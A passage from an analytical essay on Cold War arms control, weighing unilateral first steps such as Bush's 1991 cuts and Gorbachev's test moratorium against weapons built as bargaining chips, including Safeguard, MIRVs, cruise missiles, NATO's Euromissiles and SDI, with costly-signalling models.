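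When President George W. Bush's administration later proposed cutting long-range weapons through separate national decisions, Russia insisted on a treaty instead, and the two countries signed one in 2002. Corin notes that critics found even the treaty unverifiable and easy to reverse.

### A rival in collapse

People who favour building leverage can explain 1991 differently. They can argue that decades of military competition had exhausted the Soviet Union, which was short of money and had lost its allies, and that the Warsaw Pact had dissolved that July. The United States, meanwhile, had largely completed Reagan's buildup and was well ahead in conventional weapons. On this view, Bush could safely be generous because his side had already won, and the same gesture would achieve little with a confident rival whose forces were growing.

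The Los Angeles Times reported that after the August 1991 coup attempt, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, discussed how to take advantage of a Soviet Union too troubled at home to pose an immediate threat. Soviet officials also had a reason to agree to cuts because they expected to save money, which would have mattered less to a richer country. The case is therefore poor evidence that a unilateral first step would work with a rival that thinks it is winning.

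Bush moved first instead of bargaining because Soviet weakness was itself the danger. The theory of leverage would seem to recommend holding back American cuts until Moscow made concessions in return, since a desperate rival is the easiest to pressure. But Gorbachev resigned less than twelve weeks after his reply, which would have left no time for a slow build-up of pressure like the one Cooper proposes.

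The National Security Archive describes Bush's initiatives as taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. That makes it less likely that the Soviet Union's final collapse made him willing to accept nuclear cuts, although the country was already in economic difficulty when he made the proposals. It also complicates the story that Washington moved first, because some of the American steps were late answers to Soviet offers.

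Critics also complain that Bush gave away bargaining chips. Russia has since refused to negotiate limits on its tactical weapons, which it regards as compensation for NATO's stronger conventional forces, and the United States has few comparable weapons left to offer. But the old ones probably would not have won many concessions. Many were obsolete, and some of the allies they were meant to protect wanted them gone. To use them as leverage, the United States would have had to persuade Moscow that it was willing to keep them for years, even though its own generals were recommending that it scrap its nuclear artillery.

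## Why some first steps are ignored or exploited

Gorbachev answered Bush's cuts of September 1991 in eight days, but the United States had taken much longer to answer his earlier pause in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union tested no nuclear weapons from August 1985 to February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 led to a treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke. Many countries have joined an American pledge of 2022 not to blow up satellites in tests, but Russia and China have not.

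### Gorbachev's moratorium on testing

On 10 June 1985, three months after taking office, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to propose that both countries stop nuclear testing. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop alone, and he announced this the next day. Bidgood and Revill recount that he renewed the moratorium four times and kept to it until the United States tested again in February 1987.

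American officials dismissed the Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 partly because they remembered how the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had ended. In a December 1985 statement, the White House complained that the Soviet Union had broken the earlier moratorium with about 40 explosions in a few weeks (Reagan Library, 1985). Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many of Reagan's officials were determined "never to be taken in again".

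Moscow also seemed to give up very little with the new moratorium. Some officials believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", and that a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Washington would have given up more by making the same promise, because the United States was in the middle of the buildup it had begun in 1981, while Soviet modernisation had slowed so much that Moscow started only one new missile programme in the whole decade.

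Gorbachev's way of announcing the moratorium made matters worse. Matlock said that Moscow typically told a government and the public at almost the same time when it expected no agreement. But Washington then did much the same thing. Just before Gorbachev's broadcast, Reagan's officials hurried to publicise their own offer, which invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test. The Soviet news agency TASS called it a distraction.

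Some Americans also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons.

These are all reasons to doubt Gorbachev's sincerity, but the Reagan administration would probably have refused to join his test moratorium even if it had trusted him completely, because it wanted to keep testing. On 5 December 1985, Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to check for cheating if Reagan joined. Time reported that the administration, which had treated the proposal as propaganda, suddenly began listening. But within three weeks Reagan had decided that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.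 When Gorbachev renewed the moratorium in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a halt to testing was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

An American government analysis of Soviet media, published by the Reagan Library (1986), judged that Gorbachev's August speech seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, quoted by Bidgood and Revill, found that the moratorium did improve the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few officials. Alan Collins argues that Moscow's persistence despite American refusals began to reduce Western distrust.

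American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss nuclear testing. In 1988 the two countries visited each other's test sites and ran a joint experiment in measuring explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject. But these results look more like Reagan's counteroffer than Gorbachev's proposal. In 1984, before Gorbachev took office, Reagan had already suggested exchanging visits to test sites.

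### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return.

Biological weapons had little military value to Nixon. His science advisers had reported that they acted slowly, worked unreliably in the field and did not keep well in storage. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great", since the United States had a large nuclear arsenal. The United States also had a reason to discourage other countries from acquiring them. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many poorer states would find few obstacles to building some chemical or biological capability. Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He kept the chemical weapons that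 his military valued more.

The diplomatic response was good. Moscow had been insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but American diplomats saw signs of a change in August 1970, and by the following March the Soviet Union had submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. The two superpowers put forward identical texts in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention was ready for signature in April 1972. The United States had begun destroying its stocks in July 1971 and publicised the work widely. A Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted weapons facility.

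The convention had no inspection system. After signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

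One explanation is that Soviet leaders saw a chance to have a weapon their rival had given up. Another is that they never believed the Americans had given it up. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute for the study of the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have accepted American assurances whatever proof Washington offered. If so, the programme grew partly out of fear. Fear alone does not explain why Moscow signed a treaty it was going to break, though Soviet diplomats and generals may have had different aims.

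Nixon had little to bargain with, because his own officials did not think the weapons were worth keeping. This weakens the argument supporters of bargaining could make that he should have demanded inspections in exchange for his stocks. Washington also made little effort to get a stricter treaty. It joined Moscow in weakening the original British draft, and both governments seem to have treated the talks mainly as preparation for nuclear negotiations that mattered more to them.

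The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention did limited military harm to the United States, which could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon could risk moving first because the United States did not need the biological weapons he was giving up. But the treaty failed to end the biological weapons program of the Soviet Union, the country whose compliance mattered most.

### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

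In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own defunct satellites with a ground-launched missile. Such tests scatter debris that can damage other spacecraft. The following April, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests with these missiles, hoping to establish an international norm. Other countries, including South Korea and France, made the same promise.

In December 2022, the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Via Satellite (2022) reported that Russia and China voted against it and that India, which had tested such a weapon in 2019, abstained. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to forgo such tests, and a South Korean diplomat quoted by SpaceNews said that some supporters still needed time to review what a commitment would mean for them at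 home.

Neither Russia nor China has joined the pledge, and Sarah Erickson writes in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's 2026 study that the major space powers have not yet reciprocated. She thinks the pledge has still gained strength, because 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it and Italy proposed in 2025 that governments consider making it legally binding. Russia has its own initiative, a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, which it has brought to the UN every year since 2014.

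The United States gave up little with its pledge. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite with a missile, and it could still keep and develop such missiles as long as it destroyed nothing in orbit. Gorbachev's moratorium drew a similar complaint, that the Soviet Union was giving up tests it no longer needed. That explanation is weaker here, because Russia and China had also tested successfully and could have stopped with similarly little sacrifice.

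Which country moved first may have mattered more. Tong Zhao, another contributor to the annex, thinks that Moscow and Beijing now oppose a sensible measure more strongly when it comes from Washington than from a third party. He suggests that the United States should encourage other countries, particularly in the Global South, to lead such efforts, and give up the credit.

### What a step has to cost

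In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can use such steps to reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

In a simplified version, country A takes a step of restraint to convince B that it has good intentions. Winning B's trust is worth 10 to A if A is sincere, because it makes lasting restraint possible. It is worth 6 if A is exploitative, because A could then catch B off guard.

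| Cost of the step | A sincere A | An exploitative A | What B learns if A takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gains 7 | Gains 3 | Nothing, because either would take it |
| 8 | Gains 2 | Loses 2 | A is sincere |
| 12 | Loses 2 | Loses 6 | Neither would take it |

Any step that required A to give up between 6 and 10 would separate the sincere state from the cheat, but only because the sincere state has more to gain. If catching B off guard were worth 12, a cheat would take every step that a sincere A would, and no step of this kind could prove that A was sincere.

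The best signals are steps that would hurt a state faking peaceful intentions more than a sincere one. Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev, whose later initiatives were of this type. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks far more than one who only wanted to defend his country. Stopping nuclear tests, by contrast, would have been about equally useful to an aggressive leader and a peaceful one if both had finished testing.

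The moratorium became more convincing as it went on, because the Soviet Union sacrificed more with every American test it did not match. The sacrifice may have started at 3 and ended closer to 8. But Kydd's theory can explain only how B comes to believe A, not why B would want to stop testing, and in 1985 the Reagan administration did not want to.

### Safe steps and convincing steps

So far we have treated the loss from taking a step as fixed, but much of it depends on how B responds. A loses something if B exploits its restraint and nothing if B reciprocates. Call the possible loss A's exposure. Suppose reciprocation is worth 10 to A, and A thinks there is a 30% chance of it. The expected gain is then 3, and the expected loss is 70% of the exposure. These are equal when the exposure is 3 divided by 0.7, or about 4.3, so A should not take a step that exposes it to a larger loss.

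A would therefore lose an average of 2.6 by taking a step with an exposure of 8, even though that much exposure would have convinced B. A would gain an average of 0.9 from a step with an exposure of 3, but a cheat who was confident of fooling B would take that step too. The main difficulty in Osgood's plan is that the steps a cautious government can safely take first are the ones a suspicious rival has most reason to ignore.

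Kydd's theory suggests a solution, because an exploitative A also has to consider that B may not respond. If *p* is the chance that B responds, a sincere A can risk a loss of up to 10*p*/(1 − *p*), while an exploitative A can risk only up to 6*p*/(1 − *p*).

| Chance that B responds | Most that a sincere A would risk | Most that an exploitative A would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
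| 50% | 10 | 6 |

Every row has a gap between the two columns. At 30%, a sincere state would accept an exposure of 3.5, but a cheat would not. When A is less confident of a response, it only needs to find a smaller step.

In practice B would find it hard to use this gap, because it does not know how A rates its chances. A cheat who rated its chances at 50% would risk up to 6, more than a sincere but pessimistic A would risk at 30%. If B suspects A may be a confident cheat, B can learn very little from a step of 3.5.

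Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's version of the theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Players met in pairs for two rounds. The computer made each player either benign, with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). The first round was worth from one-fifth to twice as much as the second.

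The results mostly followed the pattern Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth least, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in it were benign, so cooperation was weak evidence that a player was benign. When it was worth most, the figure was nearly 85%, but many benign players were afraid to cooperate. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

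But the effect was much smaller than in the theory. Kydd had argued that benign states could always find a suitable step, however little they trusted each other at first. In the experiment, when players thought there was only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to reassure a deeply suspicious rival, because Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions favourable to the theory. Unlike these players, however, governments can make the kind of announcements that helped in Lindskold's experiments.

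### A series of steps and the patient cheat

Osgood wanted governments to take many small steps, and the simple model shows how this can help. Suppose A takes four steps and loses 2 on each. The total loss is 8, so a cheat who foresaw the whole series would not start it, but a sincere A would. The first three steps are weak evidence of sincerity, because a cheat could take them all and still break even. A therefore has to continue for some time without a response, as Osgood said it should.

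Taking four smaller steps instead of one large one lets A learn from B's responses along the way. If B's answer to an early step raises A's estimate of the chance of further cooperation from 30% to 50%, the most A can sensibly risk on the next step rises from 4.3 to 10. But the series does not reduce the total A must risk to earn B's trust. If A completes all four steps and B never answers, A loses 8, the same as on one large step.

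But B's replies also help a patient cheat. If each one is worth 2 to A, an exploitative A recovers everything it gives up at each step and can keep pretending for as long as it likes. A smooth exchange of favours can therefore be poor evidence of good intentions, because neither side loses much by taking part.

The reward for betrayal may also grow as the steps get larger, which was Wheeler's objection to GRIT. Suppose that after four steps B has lowered its guard so far that betraying it is worth 20 instead of 6. A cheat would then gain 12 overall, even if it had given up the full 8 to get there.

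Osgood's nuclear reserve is meant to keep the reward from growing that large, but it also limits how far the steps can go without inspections.

Patience is most useful to a country that expects to become stronger. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because early aggression could provoke stronger countries into stopping its rise. His example is China in the early 2000s, which generally worked within American-led institutions. This helped it avoid containment and keep its economy growing. China would have had similar reasons to cooperate whether or not its plans were hostile, so American observers could learn little about its intentions, and the United States hedged by competing with it. This problem also hurts a rising power without hostile aims, which has trouble proving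 that it isn't just waiting until it is stronger.

Yoder thinks that restraint is generally harder to prove than resolve. A leader can make a threat believable by making it in public, so that backing down would be humiliating. A leader who means to carry out the threat loses nothing by doing this. The usual ways of showing peaceful intentions require some sacrifice even from an honest government. Cutting its forces, for example, may make it less safe from third countries as well as from the rival it wants to reassure. Public promises of restraint are also less binding, because voters are more likely to punish a leader for making concessions to a rival than for going back on them.

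This gives the advocates of leverage a real advantage, although a threat that B believes may also persuade it that A is hostile.

### The conditions for success

Bidgood and Revill compared the renunciation of 1969, the moratorium of 1985 and the matched cuts of 1991 to find out why some initiatives do better than others. Their main evidence is roughly as follows:

| | 1969 renunciation | 1985 moratorium | 1991 initiatives |
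|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice to Moscow or Washington | Apparently none | A letter one day before | A briefing and a telephone call the same day |
| State of weapons programmes | Small American arsenal of doubtful value | American buildup under way, Soviet one slowing | Both buildups largely finished |
| Relations between the two countries | Tense, but both had reasons to improve them | Distrustful, though improving | Good |
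| Ease of reversal | Hard once the stocks were destroyed | Easy | Hard for the weapons destroyed |
| Result | A treaty, which Moscow broke | No matching halt | Matching cuts within eight days |

They conclude that, besides choosing a time when both countries are at similar stages of modernisation, a government should take a step that is hard to reverse and requires enough sacrifice to show real interest in arms control. They advise governments to build on agreements that already work and to discuss an initiative privately before announcing it, so that the rival is less likely to take it for propaganda.

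A government that hopes for a treaty should say exactly what its initiative covers, connect it to existing talks, and prepare for negotiations. It should also show publicly that it is keeping its promise, whether or not the rival responds or believes it. The United States did this after 1969 and Moscow cheated anyway, so both sides still need to be inspected even when one is open.

Much of this advice fits the costly-signal model and has the same problem. The steps that Bidgood and Revill think most likely to succeed require large sacrifices and are hard to undo, so a government that distrusts its rival will be reluctant to take them. Bidgood and Revill also find that a fair amount of trust must already exist for a rival to interpret an initiative correctly, and Yoder and Haynes found something similar in the laboratory. First steps seem to work best between countries that have already begun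 to trust each other.

Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish general rules. The initiatives of 1985 and 1991 differ in every row of the table, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Bidgood and Revill say they cannot tell whether Bush succeeded because he called Gorbachev personally, because the two men already had a strong relationship, or because he was offering so much. Another possible reason is that the Soviet Union was running out of money.

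The cases are also not independent. Gorbachev was involved in both 1985 and 1991, and his earlier efforts helped build the trust that Bush benefited from. All three cases come from one rivalry between two countries, each with enough nuclear weapons to remain secure if the other didn't reciprocate. And because all three are well known, they don't show how many other first steps went unnoticed.

The annex includes newer cases that are hard to classify as successes or failures. In it, Rabia Akhtar notes that India and Pakistan have each kept to a moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty. She thinks such steps are valuable mainly because they gain time and make a rival more predictable, even if no agreement follows.

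Dmitry Stefanovich makes a similar case for Russia's 2019 promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had not done so. The United States had just announced that it was leaving the treaty that banned these missiles because, it said, Russia had broken it. Washington showed no interest in discussing the promise until early 2022, and Russia dropped it in August 2025. Stefanovich believes the promise slowed the missile race in Europe for a few years, but he concedes that Russia may have lacked the capacity to build more missiles anyway.

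## Whether weapons built as bargaining chips were traded away

Russia's 2019 promise covered intermediate-range missiles, a class that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to abolish in 1987. NATO had begun deploying new missiles of this kind in Europe in 1983. People who favor building weapons for leverage regard the episode as their best evidence.

A weapon worked as a bargaining chip only if the government gave it up and received something that its rival would not have conceded anyway. A treaty that follows a buildup is not enough to show this. Of the main American weapons described as Cold War bargaining chips, the missiles in Europe come closest to meeting both conditions. The Safeguard missile defence system partly meets them, and most of the others were never traded.

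### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

Safeguard was a system of nuclear-tipped interceptors. President Johnson's version was meant to protect cities from Chinese missiles, but in 1969 Nixon redirected it to defend American missile and bomber bases against a Soviet attack. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, Safeguard's main purpose was to provide leverage in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began that November.

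Support for the system was weak. In August 1969, an amendment to deny it money failed in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. A year later, the administration defended the system in Congress as a bargaining chip. Woolf thinks Soviet leaders probably knew how weak its support was and may have discounted the system's value.

The United States traded away most of Safeguard, its missile defence system, under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972. The treaty limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States built its site in North Dakota, ran it briefly and closed it because it was not worth the cost.

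Cooper points out that Moscow refused to discuss limits on missile defence in 1967 but signed a treaty on them less than five years later, after the United States had started building its own defences. But a Soviet scientific committee had also decided by October 1967 that a national missile defence was technically impossible, and had ended the project to build one, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of later arms talks.

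American archives suggest that Moscow was soon eager for a deal. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how Moscow quickly accepted an American proposal of April 1970 to limit missile defences to the two capitals. It then offered to sign a separate treaty on missile defence. Kissinger refused, because he wanted to use the issue to restrain the Soviet buildup of offensive missiles. In the spring of 1971, Moscow agreed that some limits on those missiles would accompany the treaty.

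These limits became the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers, and they are probably the clearest concession the United States gained from Safeguard. The Soviet Union was still adding launchers, while the United States had stopped. The gain was limited, though, because the freeze left the Soviet Union with more than 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Soviet Union might have wanted a missile defence treaty even without Safeguard, but it would have had less reason to accept launcher limits in exchange.

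Nixon also treated Safeguard as more than a bargaining chip. When the head of the Soviet delegation explored a complete ban on missile defences in July 1971, Nixon rejected the idea and insisted on keeping part of the system.

### The multiple warheads that Washington kept

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. This left both countries free to deploy MIRVs, which let one missile attack several targets.

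The United States built MIRVs as a cheap way to increase its firepower and overwhelm Soviet defences, not to trade them away. But in 1969 they might have been its most valuable bargaining chip. By June of that year it had tested only seven land-based missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union would not begin testing its own until 1973. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to propose that both countries stop where they were, with no new launchers, missile defences or MIRVs. Nixon forbade him to make the Soviets this offer.

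Under pressure from Congress, the administration proposed a MIRV ban in April 1970, on terms that Kissinger expected Moscow to reject. The ban would have covered testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections. Because the United States had already tested MIRVs, it could have kept producing them, while the Soviet Union could not have tested its own. Moscow's counterproposal banned production and deployment but allowed testing and required no inspections, which would have helped the Soviet Union catch up.

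In June 1972, a White House official calculated that the missiles allowed under the freeze gave the United States about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. The lead was short-lived because the Soviet Union began fielding missiles with MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

Kissinger had seen the danger by the spring of 1973, when he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles. The United States would have kept the MIRVs it had already deployed. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, refused. Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward." In November 1974 the two countries agreed to a limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs each, far more than either had deployed when a ban was still possible.

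Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the American delegation, concluded in *Salt I* (1978) that the failure to ban MIRVs in time was a main shortcoming of the talks. He also thought pursuing bargaining chips could add to an arms race.

Kieninger calls the decision to keep MIRVs a self-defeating mistake, but the MIRV race may have hurt Moscow more than Washington. MIRVs made land-based missiles much more vulnerable, and by American estimates for 1980, those missiles carried about 75% of Soviet long-range warheads, compared with 24% of American ones. The Soviet Union also had trouble making its warheads accurate enough to destroy missile silos. And no one knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal.

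### Cruise missiles and their defenders

Long-range cruise missiles, which resemble small pilotless jets, fly low to avoid radar. Their supporters at first defended them partly as a bargaining chip for SALT II, the round of talks that followed the 1972 agreements. They were a promising chip because the Soviet Union had no comparable programme and defending against them would be expensive. A 1977 study by Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), estimated that the Soviet Union would have to spend $10–15 billion on air defences to counter them.

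Soviet officials were alarmed. According to *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history of the talks, the Soviet ambassador told Kissinger in August 1975 that Moscow could not accept an agreement that left 11,000 warheads on these missiles uncounted.

The Pentagon saw this alarm as a reason to keep the missiles. William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, boasted that they drove the Soviets "up the wall". Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted them for conventional as well as nuclear strikes, and insisted, "We cannot abandon these types of weapons."

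The military was more willing to bargain with a version of the cruise missile that it did not want. In January 1976, the Pentagon supported a plan to count surface ships carrying cruise missiles under an American ceiling if Moscow counted its Backfire bombers. President Ford said he was "dumbfounded" when Admiral James Holloway, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then told him that the Navy had no programme to put the missiles on surface ships and did not think much of the idea.

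By the late 1980s, the United States planned to put conventional cruise missiles on about 90 surface ships and 100 submarines. American officials now considered the sea-launched missile "too valuable to trade away". Limiting only the nuclear versions was also difficult because, according to the editor's preface to a monograph by Huisken, outsiders cannot reliably tell a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by looking at it or watching its tests.

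START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, therefore did little to restrict cruise missiles. Its main limits excluded sea-launched cruise missiles, and the two countries instead declared that they would each deploy no more than 880 nuclear-armed ones. For air-launched missiles, the treaty counted each of up to 150 American bombers as carrying 10, although a B-52 could carry 20, so the United States could deploy 3,000 and count only 1,500.

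Washington had refused for years to trade away its nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. Two months after signing START, Bush ordered them removed from American ships and submarines whether or not Moscow responded.

Cruise missiles became harder to trade away because people found uses for them and made plans that relied on them. In June 1978, the *New York Times* said the cruise missile programme was becoming the most extensive and expensive weapons development in the Defense Department's history. A programme of that size supports many contractors and military careers.

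Attitudes to MIRVs had hardened similarly. In 1969, Nitze included a ban among the options he drew up for the talks. By March 1970 he opposed a ban, partly because, he later recalled, the United States had come to rely more on the technology. The Joint Chiefs also made their support for SALT conditional on continued research into new offensive weapons.

Soviet weapons had defenders too. From 1987, the Soviet air force and aerospace industry supported generous START rules for bombers with cruise missiles because they hoped to expand their own role. The air force turned against the treaty when it became clear in late 1991 that there would be no money for new aircraft.

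### NATO's missiles in Europe and the INF Treaty

In 1976, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. Allied governments worried that the United States could respond to an SS-20 attack only with its long-range weapons, and might hold back for fear of a Soviet strike on American cities.

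On 12 December 1979, NATO announced that it would deploy almost 600 new American missiles in Europe. Some were fast ballistic missiles called Pershing IIs, and the rest were ground-launched cruise missiles. Deployment would not begin until 1983, to leave time for an agreement on equal limits.

NATO built these missiles partly as bargaining chips, but as Woolf notes, it also said it would need longer-range weapons in Europe even if Moscow limited the SS-20. Few people expected the Soviet Union to give up the SS-20 completely, and President Carter's officials did not plan to ask it to.

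Moscow first refused to negotiate, then relented within a year. It proposed a freeze under which it would keep the SS-20s it had already deployed and NATO would cancel its own missiles. In November 1981, Reagan proposed the much more demanding "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Some American insiders suspected that Richard Perle, the hawkish Pentagon official behind the idea of a complete ban, wanted Moscow to refuse.

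Two years of formal talks made little progress. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union encouraged opposition to the missiles in Western Europe, where protests were widespread. NATO began deploying the missiles anyway in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on both intermediate-range and long-range weapons.

For more than a year, the buildup seemed to have ended arms control. Then, in January 1985, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and US Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to hold new talks on intermediate-range weapons, long-range weapons and space. The talks opened in March, the month Gorbachev came to power. Between October 1986 and June 1987, Gorbachev offered to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, then to scrap shorter-range ones, and finally to ban both kinds worldwide.

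The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, eliminated every American and Soviet land-based missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow also accepted on-site inspections, although it had rejected intrusive checks before the deployments.

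Many of the American officials involved give the deployments much of the credit. M. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the negotiations, told Cooper that they were "absolutely essential", because Moscow had not believed that NATO could carry them out. Ronald Lehman, then at the National Security Council, recalled that the Soviets became serious in 1985, before Gorbachev took over. The new missiles could hit command posts in Moscow with little warning, and the Soviet Union could not threaten Washington in the same way.

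These recollections come from people on one side, who could not see inside the Kremlin, but they offer a plausible explanation of the Soviet walkout and return. Moscow had good reason to make no concessions while protests might still have stopped the missiles, and it had much less to gain by waiting once NATO had begun installing them.

Woolf gives more weight to the change of Soviet leader. She points out that before Gorbachev, the deployments had driven Moscow away from the talks, so they were unlikely to produce a treaty on their own. Gorbachev wanted to transform the Soviet Union and reduce the burden of military spending. Cooper replies that Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took office, and that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring him to power.

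The Soviet Union agreed to talks in January 1985, before Gorbachev took power, so his leadership cannot explain that decision. But it was only a decision to talk, and Moscow had another motive for it because the talks covered space and it wanted to stop Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev's leadership better explains the terms the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. Pressure alone might have led an older leadership to accept equal limits, but the complete ban required Moscow to destroy twice as many missiles as Washington and went further than American negotiators had expected.

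The deployments still mattered to the final bargain. Without them, Gorbachev might have cut the SS-20 force unilaterally, but the United States would have had no comparable missiles to give up in return. The deployments probably also strengthened the American demand for a complete ban.

NATO's missiles had an advantage over other bargaining chips because the alliance had offered to negotiate over them from the beginning, and because many people in the countries where they were based wanted them gone. The INF Treaty abolished the ground-launched cruise missile, while the Navy's version survived. But the treaty came eight years after NATO's decision. The threat to deploy the missiles had not been enough, so NATO had to deploy them and then keep them in place without knowing whether Moscow would ever agree.

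### The MX, the Strategic Defense Initiative and START

The START talks on long-range weapons opened in 1982. The United States particularly wanted to reduce the number of Soviet SS-18s, heavy missiles with ten warheads each, because it feared they could destroy American missiles in their silos. Cooper thinks the United States used its ten-warhead MX missile and the small, mobile Midgetman as leverage. On this account, it would build the kinds of weapons in which Moscow led unless Moscow agreed to limit them.

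The bargaining argument helped the MX in Congress. In December 1982, the House of Representatives voted to cut its production funding. A commission led by Brent Scowcroft then recommended putting 100 of the missiles in silos, partly to encourage Moscow to reduce its heavy missiles. Congress approved a smaller version of the plan.

But Woolf found no evidence that Reagan's officials intended to cancel the MX, and START did not restrain the programme. She concludes that the missile "never really served as a bargaining chip". Cooper credits START with ending the rail-based MX and Midgetman, but this is doubtful because the treaty allowed mobile missiles and Bush ended both programmes unilaterally after signing it. In September 1991 he cancelled the rail-based MX and dropped the plan to make Midgetman mobile, and in January 1992 he cancelled Midgetman altogether.

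Moscow offered much more for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. In September 1985, according to the Heritage Foundation, Gorbachev told visiting American senators that he would accept "radical reductions" in nuclear weapons if the United States abandoned SDI. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, suggested that a trade might break the deadlock, and the State Department was urging the White House to make concessions. Reagan would not accept restrictions on SDI research.

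At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev appeared to agree in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev wanted to confine research on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

Gorbachev later dropped this condition. In September 1989, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that Moscow would sign START without a new agreement on space weapons. The treaty of July 1991 placed no new limits on SDI. It halved the SS-18 force from 308 missiles to 154, leaving 1,540 warheads.

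Moscow had offered deep cuts to stop SDI but then made them while SDI continued, so something else must have persuaded it. This counts against the argument SDI's supporters could make, that the program gave the United States leverage without having to be traded away, as the Heritage Foundation had hoped.

*Negotiating Primacy* identifies several other Soviet motives. Gorbachev thought that a country able to retaliate did not need to match every American weapon. Foreign ministry experts wanted fewer warheads in silos, which were increasingly vulnerable, and more on mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. By the summer of 1991, the Soviet economy was collapsing, and Gorbachev wanted to finish START before a meeting in London where he hoped to get Western aid. He complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". The buildup may still have influenced him indirectly, because accurate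 new American missiles were one reason Soviet silos were vulnerable.

In START II, signed in January 1993, the United States did agree to give up the MX in return for Russia giving up the SS-18. By then the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX, so the United States was giving up little. Woolf thinks Russia accepted these terms, which favored the United States, because it was weak and short of money. The treaty never came into force. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia withdrew from START II, kept its SS-18s and later developed a new ten-warhead missile to replace them.

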